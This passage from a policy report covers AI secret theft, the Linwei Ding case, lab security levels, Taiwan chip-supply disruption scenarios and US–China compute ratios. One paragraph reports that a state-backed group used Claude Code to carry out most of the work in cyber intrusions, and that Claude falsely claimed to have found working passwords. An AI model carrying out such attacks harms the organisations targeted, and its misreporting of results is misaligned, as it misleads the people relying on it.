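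A good stolen method helps the thief with every later model and new chip until the thief would have discovered it independently or something better replaces it. It is also much easier to steal than several terabytes of model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a method can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every skill level. However, the thief's engineers still have to adapt the method to their own models and hardware.

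Stolen designs for chips and data centres are harder to use, because someone has to manufacture the hardware. SMIC could not simply produce a chip that Nvidia or Google had designed for TSMC's processes, and a chip design is out of date within a few generations. Knowledge of how to connect and coordinate thousands of chips is easier to use and probably stays relevant for longer. It might be particularly useful to Huawei, which builds very large systems from slower chips.

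### The Google engineer

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer involved this last kind of secret. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and US permanent resident, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's TPU chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

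Meanwhile, Ding was looking for work in China. In mid-2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a Zhisuan document quoted in the indictment mentions experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and adds that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

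Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025 to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026. The economic espionage charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in August that prosecutors had not proved this and overturned those seven convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

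The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient for a systematic and brazen theft. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions.

It is doubtful that the secrets ever helped a Chinese developer. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anybody. But in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan) and three related companies,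 according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft, which no court has found. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

American officials and commentators have sometimes claimed more than the case supports. Mahmood told Congress in April that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts, but the Justice Department announcement he cites mentions no such encounter. It says the engineer applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and planned to work with two state-controlled entities. The evidence fits an engineer who wanted to start a company with his employer's secrets and hoped for government support. Such a person could still considerably damage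 the American lead, but a search for trained spies might not find him.

### Hacking of AI companies

The figures for hacking suggest a much larger effort but show less about what it achieved. In June 2026 the security company CrowdStrike linked Chinese groups to more than 58% of state-sponsored attacks on technology companies, according to The Washington Times (2026). One group tried common passwords on large numbers of accounts and affected more than 340 American organisations. CrowdStrike counts only the attacks it detects and can attribute, and it sells protection against them. Its percentage also covers the whole technology sector and does not show how many attacks were aimed at AI developers or how many succeeded.

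OpenAI reported in 2024 that a Chinese hacking group called SweetSpecter had sent personalised emails to the company's employees to trick them into giving the group access.

In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it confidently judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations around the world, including large technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a few cases. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and humans stepped in only for a handful of decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work. The group used Claude as a customer under false pretences, and Anthropic did not report that the group had stolen any model weights. But if a model can do most of the work of an intrusion, China can attempt many more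 intrusions with the same number of skilled hackers.

Malicious actors have stolen model weights in only a few known cases, as Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from the autumn of 2026. No public evidence identifies a frontier American model that China has stolen. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on all known attempts to get at their weights. He warned that a single theft could wipe out the American lead. A theft could erase the lead in models for some months, but the US would still have its lead in compute.

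Mahmood cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, in which anonymous industry insiders said that states regularly steal frontier weights. The claim doesn't specify which models were stolen, when or by whom. It may still be true, since a careful thief would leave few traces and a company that discovered a theft would have reasons not to disclose it.

China's released models are indirect evidence that large-scale commercial use of stolen frontier weights is unlikely. A lightly altered copy of a stolen American model should perform about as well as the original on all kinds of tasks, but the best Chinese models trail American ones by months and do especially badly in computer security. This gap is little evidence, however, of whether an intelligence service has a copy that it uses in secret.

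### How secure the laboratories are

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop. The study identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
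|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

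China could mount operations in the two highest categories, so a laboratory at SL3 would be reasonably safe from criminals but not from a Chinese intelligence agency that had decided to steal its best model.

The leading developers do not publish a rating on this scale, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. However, the security standard that Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 corresponds roughly to SL3. It was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, among others, but expressly excluded state programmes that single out the company. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave its most sensitive systems. At 10 megabits a second, copying a file of 2.8 terabytes would take 26 days instead of six hours, giving the company far more time to notice.

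No leading developer is known to have claimed to meet SL5. The first version of a detailed standard for it, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. In an essay for IFP, the scale's creators have proposed a national programme to reach SL5. They also warn that AI will make attackers with few resources more capable. If a model can do the work of dozens of hackers, a defence adequate against ten may no longer be enough.

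Protecting weights does not automatically protect methods. The 2026 RAND study lists 44 ways to obtain methods and sets out five security levels for them, in addition to whatever protects the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the first two levels ordinary good practice that imposes little burden. The third adds rules for classifying information, a programme to detect insider threats, and separate networks for sensitive work. At the top two levels, researchers would work in isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, and each would see only part of the company's work. They would also need government-standard vetting and have to accept limits on their travel and communication.

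### The price of tighter security

Such restrictions would slow research, because researchers make progress partly by talking to colleagues about what has worked. Suppose that strict security makes a developer's research 10% slower. In a year it would lose 1.2 months of progress. If the theft of a new model would cost the United States a lead of six months, the security is worth its cost only if it lowers the yearly probability of such a theft by at least

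1.2 ÷ 6 = 20 percentage points

That test is easy to pass if strong attackers are already getting in regularly, but hard if theft is rare, especially as the thief's gain fades within months while lost research time accumulates. But the calculation considers only the race with China. Stolen weights could also help someone carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons, which may justify strict security for the most dangerous models even if theft is unlikely. The measures at the third level make sense on either view, since RAND thinks a company could adopt them without fundamentally changing how it works.

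Companies may still spend too little on security, because a developer that loses its weights suffers a commercial loss while much of the damage to national security falls on others. Mahmood makes this argument in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026) and wants the government to set standards with the industry. Congress has told the Defense Department to write a security framework for AI, but the framework applies only to direct military contractors and has no implementation deadline.

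Vetting staff is the most contentious measure. About 38% of the top AI researchers at American laboratories and research institutions took their first degree in China, according to a 2022 estimate that Mahmood cites. He considers unvetted foreign staff a tremendous insider threat, citing China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and Chinese agents' pressure on researchers abroad.

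A degree from a Chinese university is very poor evidence of spying, even if the pressure is real. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers from China and two of them are spies. A screening process that caught both and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others would put about 50 innocent people under suspicion. Many more researchers might decide to leave. In 2022, the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, after critics said it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects.

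Driving these researchers away could also transfer more knowledge to China than spying does. Researchers who no longer feel welcome in the United States might accept the shortage of compute at Chinese companies, and they would bring years of experience that security measures can't protect.

Companies can look for suspicious behaviour instead. Ding sent hundreds of confidential files to a personal account over the course of a year, ran a company he had not disclosed, and had someone else use his badge while he was abroad. An employer can check for all of these without asking where an employee was born. Limiting how many people can see each secret would also help protect against theft by employees of any nationality who are short of money, angry with their manager or planning a start-up.

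## How a Taiwan crisis would interrupt the supply of AI chips

A crisis over Taiwan could stop American companies from buying new AI chips. Smuggling, copying and theft help China catch up but don't have that effect. If Beijing closed the island's airports and ports, most deliveries of new AI chips would end within weeks, even if the factories were undamaged. American factories could not yet replace those deliveries, because the AI processors they make still go to Taiwan for packaging. How long the interruption lasted would depend mainly on whether Taiwan's factories survived and whether their foreign suppliers kept supplying them.

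### Taiwan's share of each step

TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, and only Samsung and Intel compete with it at that level. It makes nearly all of its newest chips, the 2-nanometre generation, in Taiwan. The island has a smaller share of chipmaking as a whole, with three-quarters of the world's foundry revenue (earned by making chips that other companies designed), according to a Barron's article in Mint.

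The dependence is even greater in advanced packaging. TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, including the CoWoS process that AI chips depend on, so chips from its American factory have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging. TSMC plans three more packaging plants at Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, where two are already in mass production, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*.

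Taiwan's share of server assembly is harder to quantify because Taiwanese companies run factories in several countries. Foxconn is Nvidia's largest server maker, and Nvidia plans to spend about $150 billion a year in Taiwan, at least ten times as much as five years ago, The Telegraph India reports. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers on the island. AMD's rival system, Helios, relies on Taiwanese companies for both packaging and servers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Assembly would be the easiest of these steps to move, since it joins finished components and needs no lithography, but a server factory in Mexico or Texas would still run out of chips to install.

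### What Arizona makes now

TSMC's first fab (chip factory) in Phoenix has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. Its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026. However, phone chips are much smaller than AI processors and do not need the same packaging.

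TSMC's Arizona fab can make AI processors but cannot finish them. Its wafers still need to be cut into dies, tested and packaged in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could be inching closer to making 'all American' chips*. Jacobs recounts in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that Jensen Huang went to Phoenix to celebrate the first AI wafer TSMC had made there for Nvidia, and that the wafer then had to go to Taiwan.

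TSMC's other American fabs are years apart in their progress. The dates below come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*.

| Fab | Stage | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 (4 nm) | Working | Since late 2024 |
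| Arizona 2 (3 nm) | Building complete, tools going in from late 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona 3 (2 nm and its successor) | Tools due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Arizona 5 | Construction began in December 2026 | No date |
| Texas (2 nm or better) | Proposal only | Not before 2031 |

The packaging dates matter more for AI. TSMC has begun building a packaging plant in Arizona and aims to offer CoWoS there before 2029, according to Reuters' *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029* (2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, planned to finish its own Arizona plant by mid-2027 and start production by early 2028. TSMC and Amkor have agreed to bring several of TSMC's packaging methods to Arizona but have not disclosed the details, so it is uncertain whether Amkor could package Nvidia's best chips by then.

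If a crisis began in 2027, TSMC could keep making processors in Arizona but would have no way to package them in the United States. Intel, TSMC's main rival in packaging, could take some of the work. But Nvidia would first have to adapt its chips to Intel's methods and test them, and Intel would need far more capacity than its present customers use.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (July 2026) put TSMC's American programme at $265 billion and a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants. Only one of the 12 is making chips in volume.

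Forecasts of the American share of chip production vary because they measure different things. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans use were made in the United States, and that the share will rise to 40% and then 50%. Jacobs reports that by 2030 the United States would still make only about 10% of the world's chips. Taiwan's output will also grow, since TSMC says it is working on 13 leading-edge fabs and packaging plants there and only five or six fabs abroad.

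### From a quarantine to an invasion

China could interrupt this supply with very different amounts of force. The times below are rough estimates that assume peacetime production and construction speeds.

| Case | What stops first | When deliveries fall | Recovery once the crisis ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Cargo flights | Within days or weeks | Weeks |
| Blockade | All exports, then imports of memory and gas | Within days | Weeks if the fabs kept running, otherwise four months or more |
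| Strikes on the power grid | Production | Within days or weeks | Months |
| Strikes on fabs | New wafers | After about ten weeks, if packaging and exports continue | Two to four years, or longer |
| Invasion | Exports and production together | Within days | Years |

Each interruption would reach data centres somewhat later, because server makers outside Taiwan would have some chips in hand and installation takes weeks or months. But nobody keeps a reserve of chips comparable to the 400 million barrels of oil that the International Energy Agency could release after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, and customers would struggle to build one now. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked in December that he had no more wafers to share with them.

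### A quarantine

*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), an essay for Rice University's Baker Institute, describes a hypothetical quarantine of Taiwan that begins in May 2027 with live-fire exercises. Beijing then orders aircraft bound for Taiwan to land first at Xiamen or Quanzhou, on the Chinese coast opposite the island. Ships must be inspected at a Chinese port or in a zone off Fujian province. Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that chips, and the coal and gas for the fabs' power stations, will get through. London insurers warn shipping companies anyway, and most air cargo companies stop flying.

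AI chips are light and very valuable, so they usually travel by air, and the loss of cargo flights would probably affect the supply before a fuel shortage did. Inspections alone would do less harm. If every shipment waited two weeks for an inspector, customers would get no new chips for two weeks and then the usual quantity. Supply would fall for longer only if inspectors could not keep up, Beijing held cargo back, or carriers refused to fly.

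Beijing may not be able to control how carriers react. Commercial shippers avoided the area in August 2022, when China held military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited the island. A government could offer to insure flights itself, but pilots and airlines might still refuse to fly.

Recovery from a short quarantine would be quick because the fabs would have kept working and the finished chips could leave on the first flights. However, Beijing could tighten and relax the inspections for months, leaving customers unsure from one month to the next whether they would receive any chips. Washington would also find it harder to fire first at coast guard ships than to resist an invasion.

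### A blockade and the evidence from Hormuz

In a blockade, China's armed forces would close Taiwan's ports and airspace, so exports would stop at once. The first serious shortage would probably be of high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, because packaging cannot start without it. TSMC could keep making processor wafers for longer, until it ran short of power, chemicals, specialty gases or spare parts. Its technicians could maintain many of the machines, but foreign engineers could no longer fly in for difficult repairs.

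The Hormuz closure tested Taiwan's fuel supply. Taiwan imports most of its energy, and about 35% of its energy comes from liquefied natural gas, much of it from the Middle East. According to the Barron's article, Taiwan responded by starting up some of its coal-fired plants, 40% of which are normally idle, and buying coal from Indonesia and Australia. It also had at least three months' supply of oil. Chipmakers that had relied on helium from Qatar bought it from American producers at a higher price.

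Tiffany Hsiao, a fund manager at Matthews Asia, expected Taiwan's chip companies to cope for a while, perhaps through the summer. They could pay more for supplies and delay chips for phones and computers to protect AI products. This would help AI developers in any partial shortage, since TSMC could first cut production of its many less urgent chips.

But nearly all of these measures depended on open ports. A blockade would stop the Indonesian coal and American helium along with the gas. The oil would keep vehicles and some generators running, but Taiwan makes little of its electricity from it. Gas is much harder to stockpile than oil, because it stays liquid only at about −160°C and needs insulated tanks. If the tanks held enough for two weeks of normal use, and rationing and the remaining coal cut gas use by half, the supply would last four weeks. The government would then have to choose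 between fabs, homes and hospitals. Hormuz is therefore good evidence that Taiwan can replace one supplier with another, but not of how long it could manage without any.

Whether the fabs kept running would make a large difference to the recovery. If they ran through a three-month blockade and stored what they made, customers would receive much of the delayed output soon after it ended. If the fabs shut down early and the production line emptied, TSMC would have to restart the machines and then make new chips, which takes about three months from starting wafer to finished chip. Assuming one month for the restart:

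3 months of blockade + 1 month to restart + 3 months of production = 7 months without deliveries

The real outcome would probably lie in between, because TSMC might store processors it had no memory for, which it could package quickly once Korean memory arrived. The location and size of TSMC's memory stocks therefore matter to American companies, but they are hard to determine from company results or export figures.

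### Strikes on power or fabs

A fab needs a steady supply of electricity. If missile strikes cut the power, machines would stop mid-process and ruin some of the wafers inside them. Air filters and cooling would also stop, and engineers would have to clean and recalibrate the equipment before using it again. Taiwan could probably repair lines and substations faster than power stations or gas terminals, so recovery might take weeks or many months, depending on what was hit.

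If strikes hit only the fabs, and the packaging plants and airports still worked, deliveries could continue for about ten weeks using wafers already finished. Damage to the packaging plants would reduce deliveries much sooner. It would also delay processors made in Arizona, because TSMC has nowhere else to package them until its American packaging plant opens.

TSMC's Arizona fabs give a rough idea of how long rebuilding would take. TSMC began building the first in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, more than three years later. It completed the building for the second in 2025 and expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. Replacing only the machines in a surviving building might therefore take about two years, and replacing a whole fab might take three or four.

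Rebuilding in Taiwan could take less time than those times, because TSMC has more experienced builders and suppliers close by there. It could also take far longer, because TSMC would have to replace many fabs at once. Yadav and Reason, in a 2023 report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, cite an estimate that TSMC owned half of all ASML's machines. ASML sold those machines over many years and could not replace them in one or two.

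Chinese commanders would have reasons to spare the fabs, since Chinese industry also uses Taiwanese chips and Beijing might hope to own the factories. Striking the power supply instead would leave more of the fabs intact for later use. It would also be harder to distinguish from an ordinary military campaign, in which an attacker wants to cut power to radars and command posts.

### An invasion

An invasion would cause all of these interruptions at once. Commercial flights would end in the first hours, fuel and materials would stop arriving, and employees would shelter, flee or join the defence. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's factories "not operable". He had an interest in discouraging an invasion, but his reasoning was sound because the factories depend on daily contact with suppliers and experts abroad.

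The fighting might also spread to those suppliers. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings and many of the specialty chemicals needed to make chips. In 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. Under that legal designation, Japan could use its armed forces. If war disrupted Japanese factories or Korean shipping, TSMC's fab in Arizona could also run short of materials, and packaging plants everywhere could run short of memory.

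American companies could not count on regaining access to Taiwan's fabs even after the fighting ended. If Taiwan repelled the invasion, TSMC would still have to repair what it could and persuade its engineers to return. If China won and the fabs could still operate, the Chinese government would decide who could buy their chips.

### Whether China could run captured fabs

Chinese troops could occupy a fab without being able to run it. TSMC's leading processes need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML, chemicals from Japan and design software from American and British companies. Yadav and Reason think it unlikely that an occupied TSMC could stay at the cutting edge without ASML's support. They also doubt such machines would work well for even a day without skilled staff.

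Some of those staff might make the problem worse on purpose. Yadav and Reason compare ways in which Taiwan could keep its fabs from China:

- **Demolition.** They doubt that a threat to blow up the fabs would deter Beijing, which wants Taiwan mainly for political reasons. Carrying it out could damage Taiwanese morale and leave the United States with less reason to come to the island's aid.
- **Sabotage.** They find subtle damage more credible. Photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, are one possible target, because a small change could spoil every wafer printed from them.
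- **Evacuation.** Taking key engineers to another country would remove knowledge that is not written down. But somebody would have to identify the right people in advance and get them off the island during a war.
- **Sanctions.** They expect other countries to impose sanctions but doubt that these would last, since they would hurt everyone involved.

Taiwan's officials seem to prefer sabotage to demolition. Chen Ming-tong, when he headed the National Security Bureau, compared TSMC to a golden hen that would lay no golden eggs for China. Collins and Erickson point out that employees could ruin TSMC's output without breaking anything, just by working less carefully than usual. Even if China forced engineers to keep working, coercion would be a poor way to get them to solve difficult problems.

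A captured fab could still be useful to China. Chinese engineers might restart older production lines that use the same kinds of machine as SMIC. They could also examine the extreme ultraviolet machines and take parts from them. An undamaged machine would contain a full set of the mirrors that the team building China's prototype in Shenzhen has struggled to obtain. Access to these machines might shorten China's programme to build its own by years, though it would not give China TSMC's production.

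Beijing could gain more if the fabs kept running. In Collins and Erickson's scenario, the quarantine lasts three months and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Two Chinese companies then offer to buy 51% of TSMC, about $153 billion at the lower value. In return, Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island. If TSMC and Taipei accept, China would control working factories with their staff and suppliers still in place. It could favour compliant customers, stop TSMC from expanding in Arizona and discourage other governments from imposing new export controls.

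The purchase is the weakest part of this scenario. When Collins and Erickson wrote, American investors held 41% of TSMC's Taiwan-traded shares and 68% of its American-listed securities. If the US government stopped them from selling, the Chinese buyers would need at least 86% of everyone else's shares to reach a 51% stake. Taiwan's government could also veto a sale, especially if it first gave itself a "golden share", as Britain did with Rolls-Royce.

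Beijing could influence where TSMC's chips go without owning the company. Its inspectors could let phone chips through and hold back AI processors meant for American companies. Beijing might also let some of those processors through so that their buyers would argue against a military response. Collins and Erickson call a takeover without war a low-probability event, but partial control over exports seems easier to achieve.

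This distinction also affects how long sanctions would last. If an invasion had wrecked the fabs, an embargo on chemicals and tools would do little further harm to the fabs' former customers, who would be getting no chips anyway. If China had gained control of working fabs, the same embargo would cut off chips that the whole world was still receiving, so American allies would be much more reluctant to join it.

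### The economic cost

The most specific estimate comes from a confidential study that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body, commissioned in 2022. According to Jacobs, the study estimated that economic output would fall by 11% in the US and 16% in China if Taiwan's chip exports stopped. US output is now about $30 trillion a year, so an 11% fall would be more than $3 trillion.

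Those figures are based on a complete halt in the supply of Taiwanese chips, so they fit a blockade or invasion much better than a quarantine that delays shipments. They are also based on the economy before the AI boom. Data centres that need new chips from Taiwan now make up a larger share of American investment, which would make the loss worse. The fab in Arizona would reduce the loss slightly, at least for chips that do not need advanced packaging.

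China would plausibly lose more than the United States because its factories assemble so much of the world's electronics, often using Taiwanese chips. Its potential loss may have shrunk since 2022, as American rules have forced Chinese AI companies to rely less on TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning the use of foreign foundries for advanced chips. In a war, both countries would also lose trade and shipping unrelated to semiconductors.

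Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said a blockade of Taiwan and the destruction of its chipmaking capacity would be "an economic apocalypse". This is a political warning rather than an estimate, but it is consistent with the study on the scale of the danger. Eyck Freymann, a fellow at the Hoover Institution, expects a serious Taiwan crisis to do far more commercial and financial damage than the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

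### How likely a crisis is

US intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and had no fixed timetable for unification. The year 2027 had attracted attention because Xi has told the armed forces to reach a set of modernisation goals by then. China's intentions could change in less time than the United States would need to build a chip-packaging plant.

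Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket were less reassuring. In the spring of 2026, before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they put the chance of a Chinese invasion by the end of 2027 at 20%. If the risk is spread evenly over the roughly 20 months that remained, this is about 12% a year, or between 13% and 14% for the 13 months left at the start of December 2026. These figures may be too high, since prediction markets often overprice unlikely events. One reason is that anyone who bets against such events has to tie up money for a long time to earn a small return.

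Neither figure covers a blockade or quarantine without an invasion. Since China would almost certainly close Taiwan's ports and airspace during an invasion, the chance of a closure must be at least as high as the chance of an invasion, and it is probably higher because China could close them without landing troops. Freymann thinks that American military successes in Venezuela and Iran have made Beijing more inclined to move against Taiwan without using force.

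China already practises some of what a quarantine would require. Its coast guard and fishing boats are always around Taiwan, partly, Freymann believes, to show that China could disrupt deliveries to the island's ports at any time. During the Computex technology fair in Taipei in June 2026, Taiwan reported 79 Chinese warplanes nearby, and the Chinese and Taiwanese coast guards confronted each other near the Taiwanese-controlled Pratas Islands. Such operations have gone on for years without a quarantine, so they are weak evidence that one is imminent. But they mean Beijing could begin one with ships already in the area, and the first days might look much like another exercise.

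## Who would hold more computing power after Taiwan's supply stopped

If Taiwan stopped supplying AI chips, American companies would keep the chips they already have, but their computing power would almost stop growing. They own roughly seven times as much compute as China can use, and Chinese factories make too few chips to close that gap quickly. By a rough estimate, the United States would still have about three times China's compute after three years without Taiwanese chips. China could catch up much sooner if it took over Taiwan's factories in working order and could still get memory for the chips made there.

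### Total, growth and ratio

A cut-off would hardly change total computing power at first. Chips already in data centres would keep running, because the electricity, cooling and occasional spare parts they need don't have to come from Taiwan. The total would then decline slowly as old chips failed and owners could not replace them.

Growth in the world's computing power would collapse within months. Most of that computing power is less than a year old, so developers counting on next year's chips for their next model would have to plan around this year's chips instead.

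The ratio of US to Chinese computing power could move either way, because China also buys chips made in Taiwan, legally or through smugglers. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. But that estimate covers chips used throughout the economy, including those in cars and electronics. For AI alone, the ratio depends on how many chips each country has when the supply stops and how many it can still obtain afterwards.

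### The stocks at the end of 2026

A simple model is enough to show how these quantities interact:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − share retired) + new chips

No published estimate gives the world's stock for the end of 2026, but it can be derived. The stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after tripling that year, and sales have been growing about 2.5 times a year:

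20 million − (20 million ÷ 3) ≈ 13.3 million sold in 2025

13.3 million × 2.5 ≈ 33 million sold in 2026

20 million + 33 million ≈ 53 million at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, which would put the stock at 52 million. If the five large American companies still own 71% of it, they have about 38 million.

Feith, in an article for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. A B300 counts as about 3.4 H100s by total processing performance, so this comes to roughly 23 million H100-equivalents. That figure would put the American stock nearer 31 million.

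For the compute that China can use, the Institute for Progress gives 4.6 million H100-equivalents and ChinaTalk's November estimate implies about six million. The midpoint is 5.3 million, of which Chinese companies rent about 1.1 million abroad. The American lead at the end of 2026 is therefore

38 million ÷ 5.3 million ≈ 7.2

or about six with the lower American stock. The lead was only about five to one a year earlier on the same basis, because the American stock has since grown faster than China's. Both totals still include some of the same rented chips, but too few to change the result much.

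The calculations below also assume that chips are retired, and use rates of 10% and 20% a year for both countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not deduct retired chips, because AI hardware generally lasts several years and most of the stock was shipped in the last two. That is sensible while sales are growing quickly, but retirement matters more once sales stop and the stock ages.

### How many new chips each country would get

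In this scenario, Taiwan's chip supply stops at the start of 2027 and does not return for three years. This is close to the worst case, in which fighting destroys the factories. The table shows new chips for 2027, 2028 and 2029, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Case | New American chips | New Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 48, 96, 192 | 4.2, 8.4, 16.8 |
| Taiwanese supply stops | 1.2, 2.4, 6 | 1.5, 2.5, 4.5 |
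| Supply stops and China loses smuggling and renting | 1.2, 2.4, 6 | 1, 2, 4 |
| China controls intact Taiwanese output | 1.2, 2.4, 6 | 31, 32, 34 |

Without a crisis, new supply doubles every year in both countries. This is slower than the recent 2.5-fold growth because, according to CNAS (2026), chip production now limits new AI computing capacity and factories take years to build. Doubling also fits Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia's output will rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. China's growth rate for 2027 is the one the Institute for Progress expected for that year.

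American companies acquired about 24 million H100-equivalents in 2026. This scenario assumes that if Taiwan's supply stopped, they would get 5% of that amount in 2027. Chmura, an American economics consultancy, found that 94% of US imports of graphics processors came from Taiwan as of January 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of all the most advanced logic chips at 62%, but many of those chips do not need the packaging that AI chips get in Taiwan, so it would be too optimistic to assume that 38% of the AI supply would survive. The scenario has American companies getting 10% of the 2026 amount in 2028 and 25% in 2029 as packaging plants open in Arizona, but these figures are little more than a guess about how fast the plants would grow.

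Chinese factories make one million H100-equivalents in 2027, two million in 2028 and four million in 2029. The 2028 figure starts with the roughly one million that Epoch AI expects from Huawei if it uses only Chinese HBM. Huawei's chips with slower memory could add 0.4 million, and other Chinese designers might add about half a million. Epoch AI expects those designers to get 35% of the HBM made by CXMT, the main Chinese supplier. The 2027 and 2029 figures come from halving and doubling the 2028 total.

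Smugglers could still take chips from existing stocks abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2025, so China would gain about half a million a year if smuggling continued at that rate. Smuggled chips would keep working after the smuggling ended, whereas the owners of rented chips could cut off access in a day.

If China controlled Taiwan's output, it would get 30 million H100-equivalents a year, about what Taiwan supplied in 2026, but would lose its smuggled and rented chips. The 30 million figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the factories never stop and that foreign companies keep sending them memory, chemicals and spare parts.

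### The balance after one, two and three years

The ratios below are this report's own calculations from the estimates and assumptions above. No source publishes them. Each cell gives American compute as a multiple of China's, first with 10% of chips retired each year and then with 20%.

| Case | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 9.2 / 9.3 | 10.3 / 10.5 | 10.9 / 11.0 |
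| Taiwanese supply stops | 5.6 / 5.5 | 4.2 / 3.9 | 3.1 / 2.8 |
| Supply stops and China loses smuggling and renting | 7.4 / 7.2 | 5.4 / 5.0 | 3.8 / 3.4 |
| China controls intact Taiwanese output | 1.0 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.3 |

The United States does badly in every case except the first, even where it stays well ahead of China. With 10% of its computing power retired each year, it would have about 37 million H100-equivalents after three years without Taiwanese supply, roughly a ninth of the 345 million it could have expected without a crisis. It would still have three times as much computing power as China.

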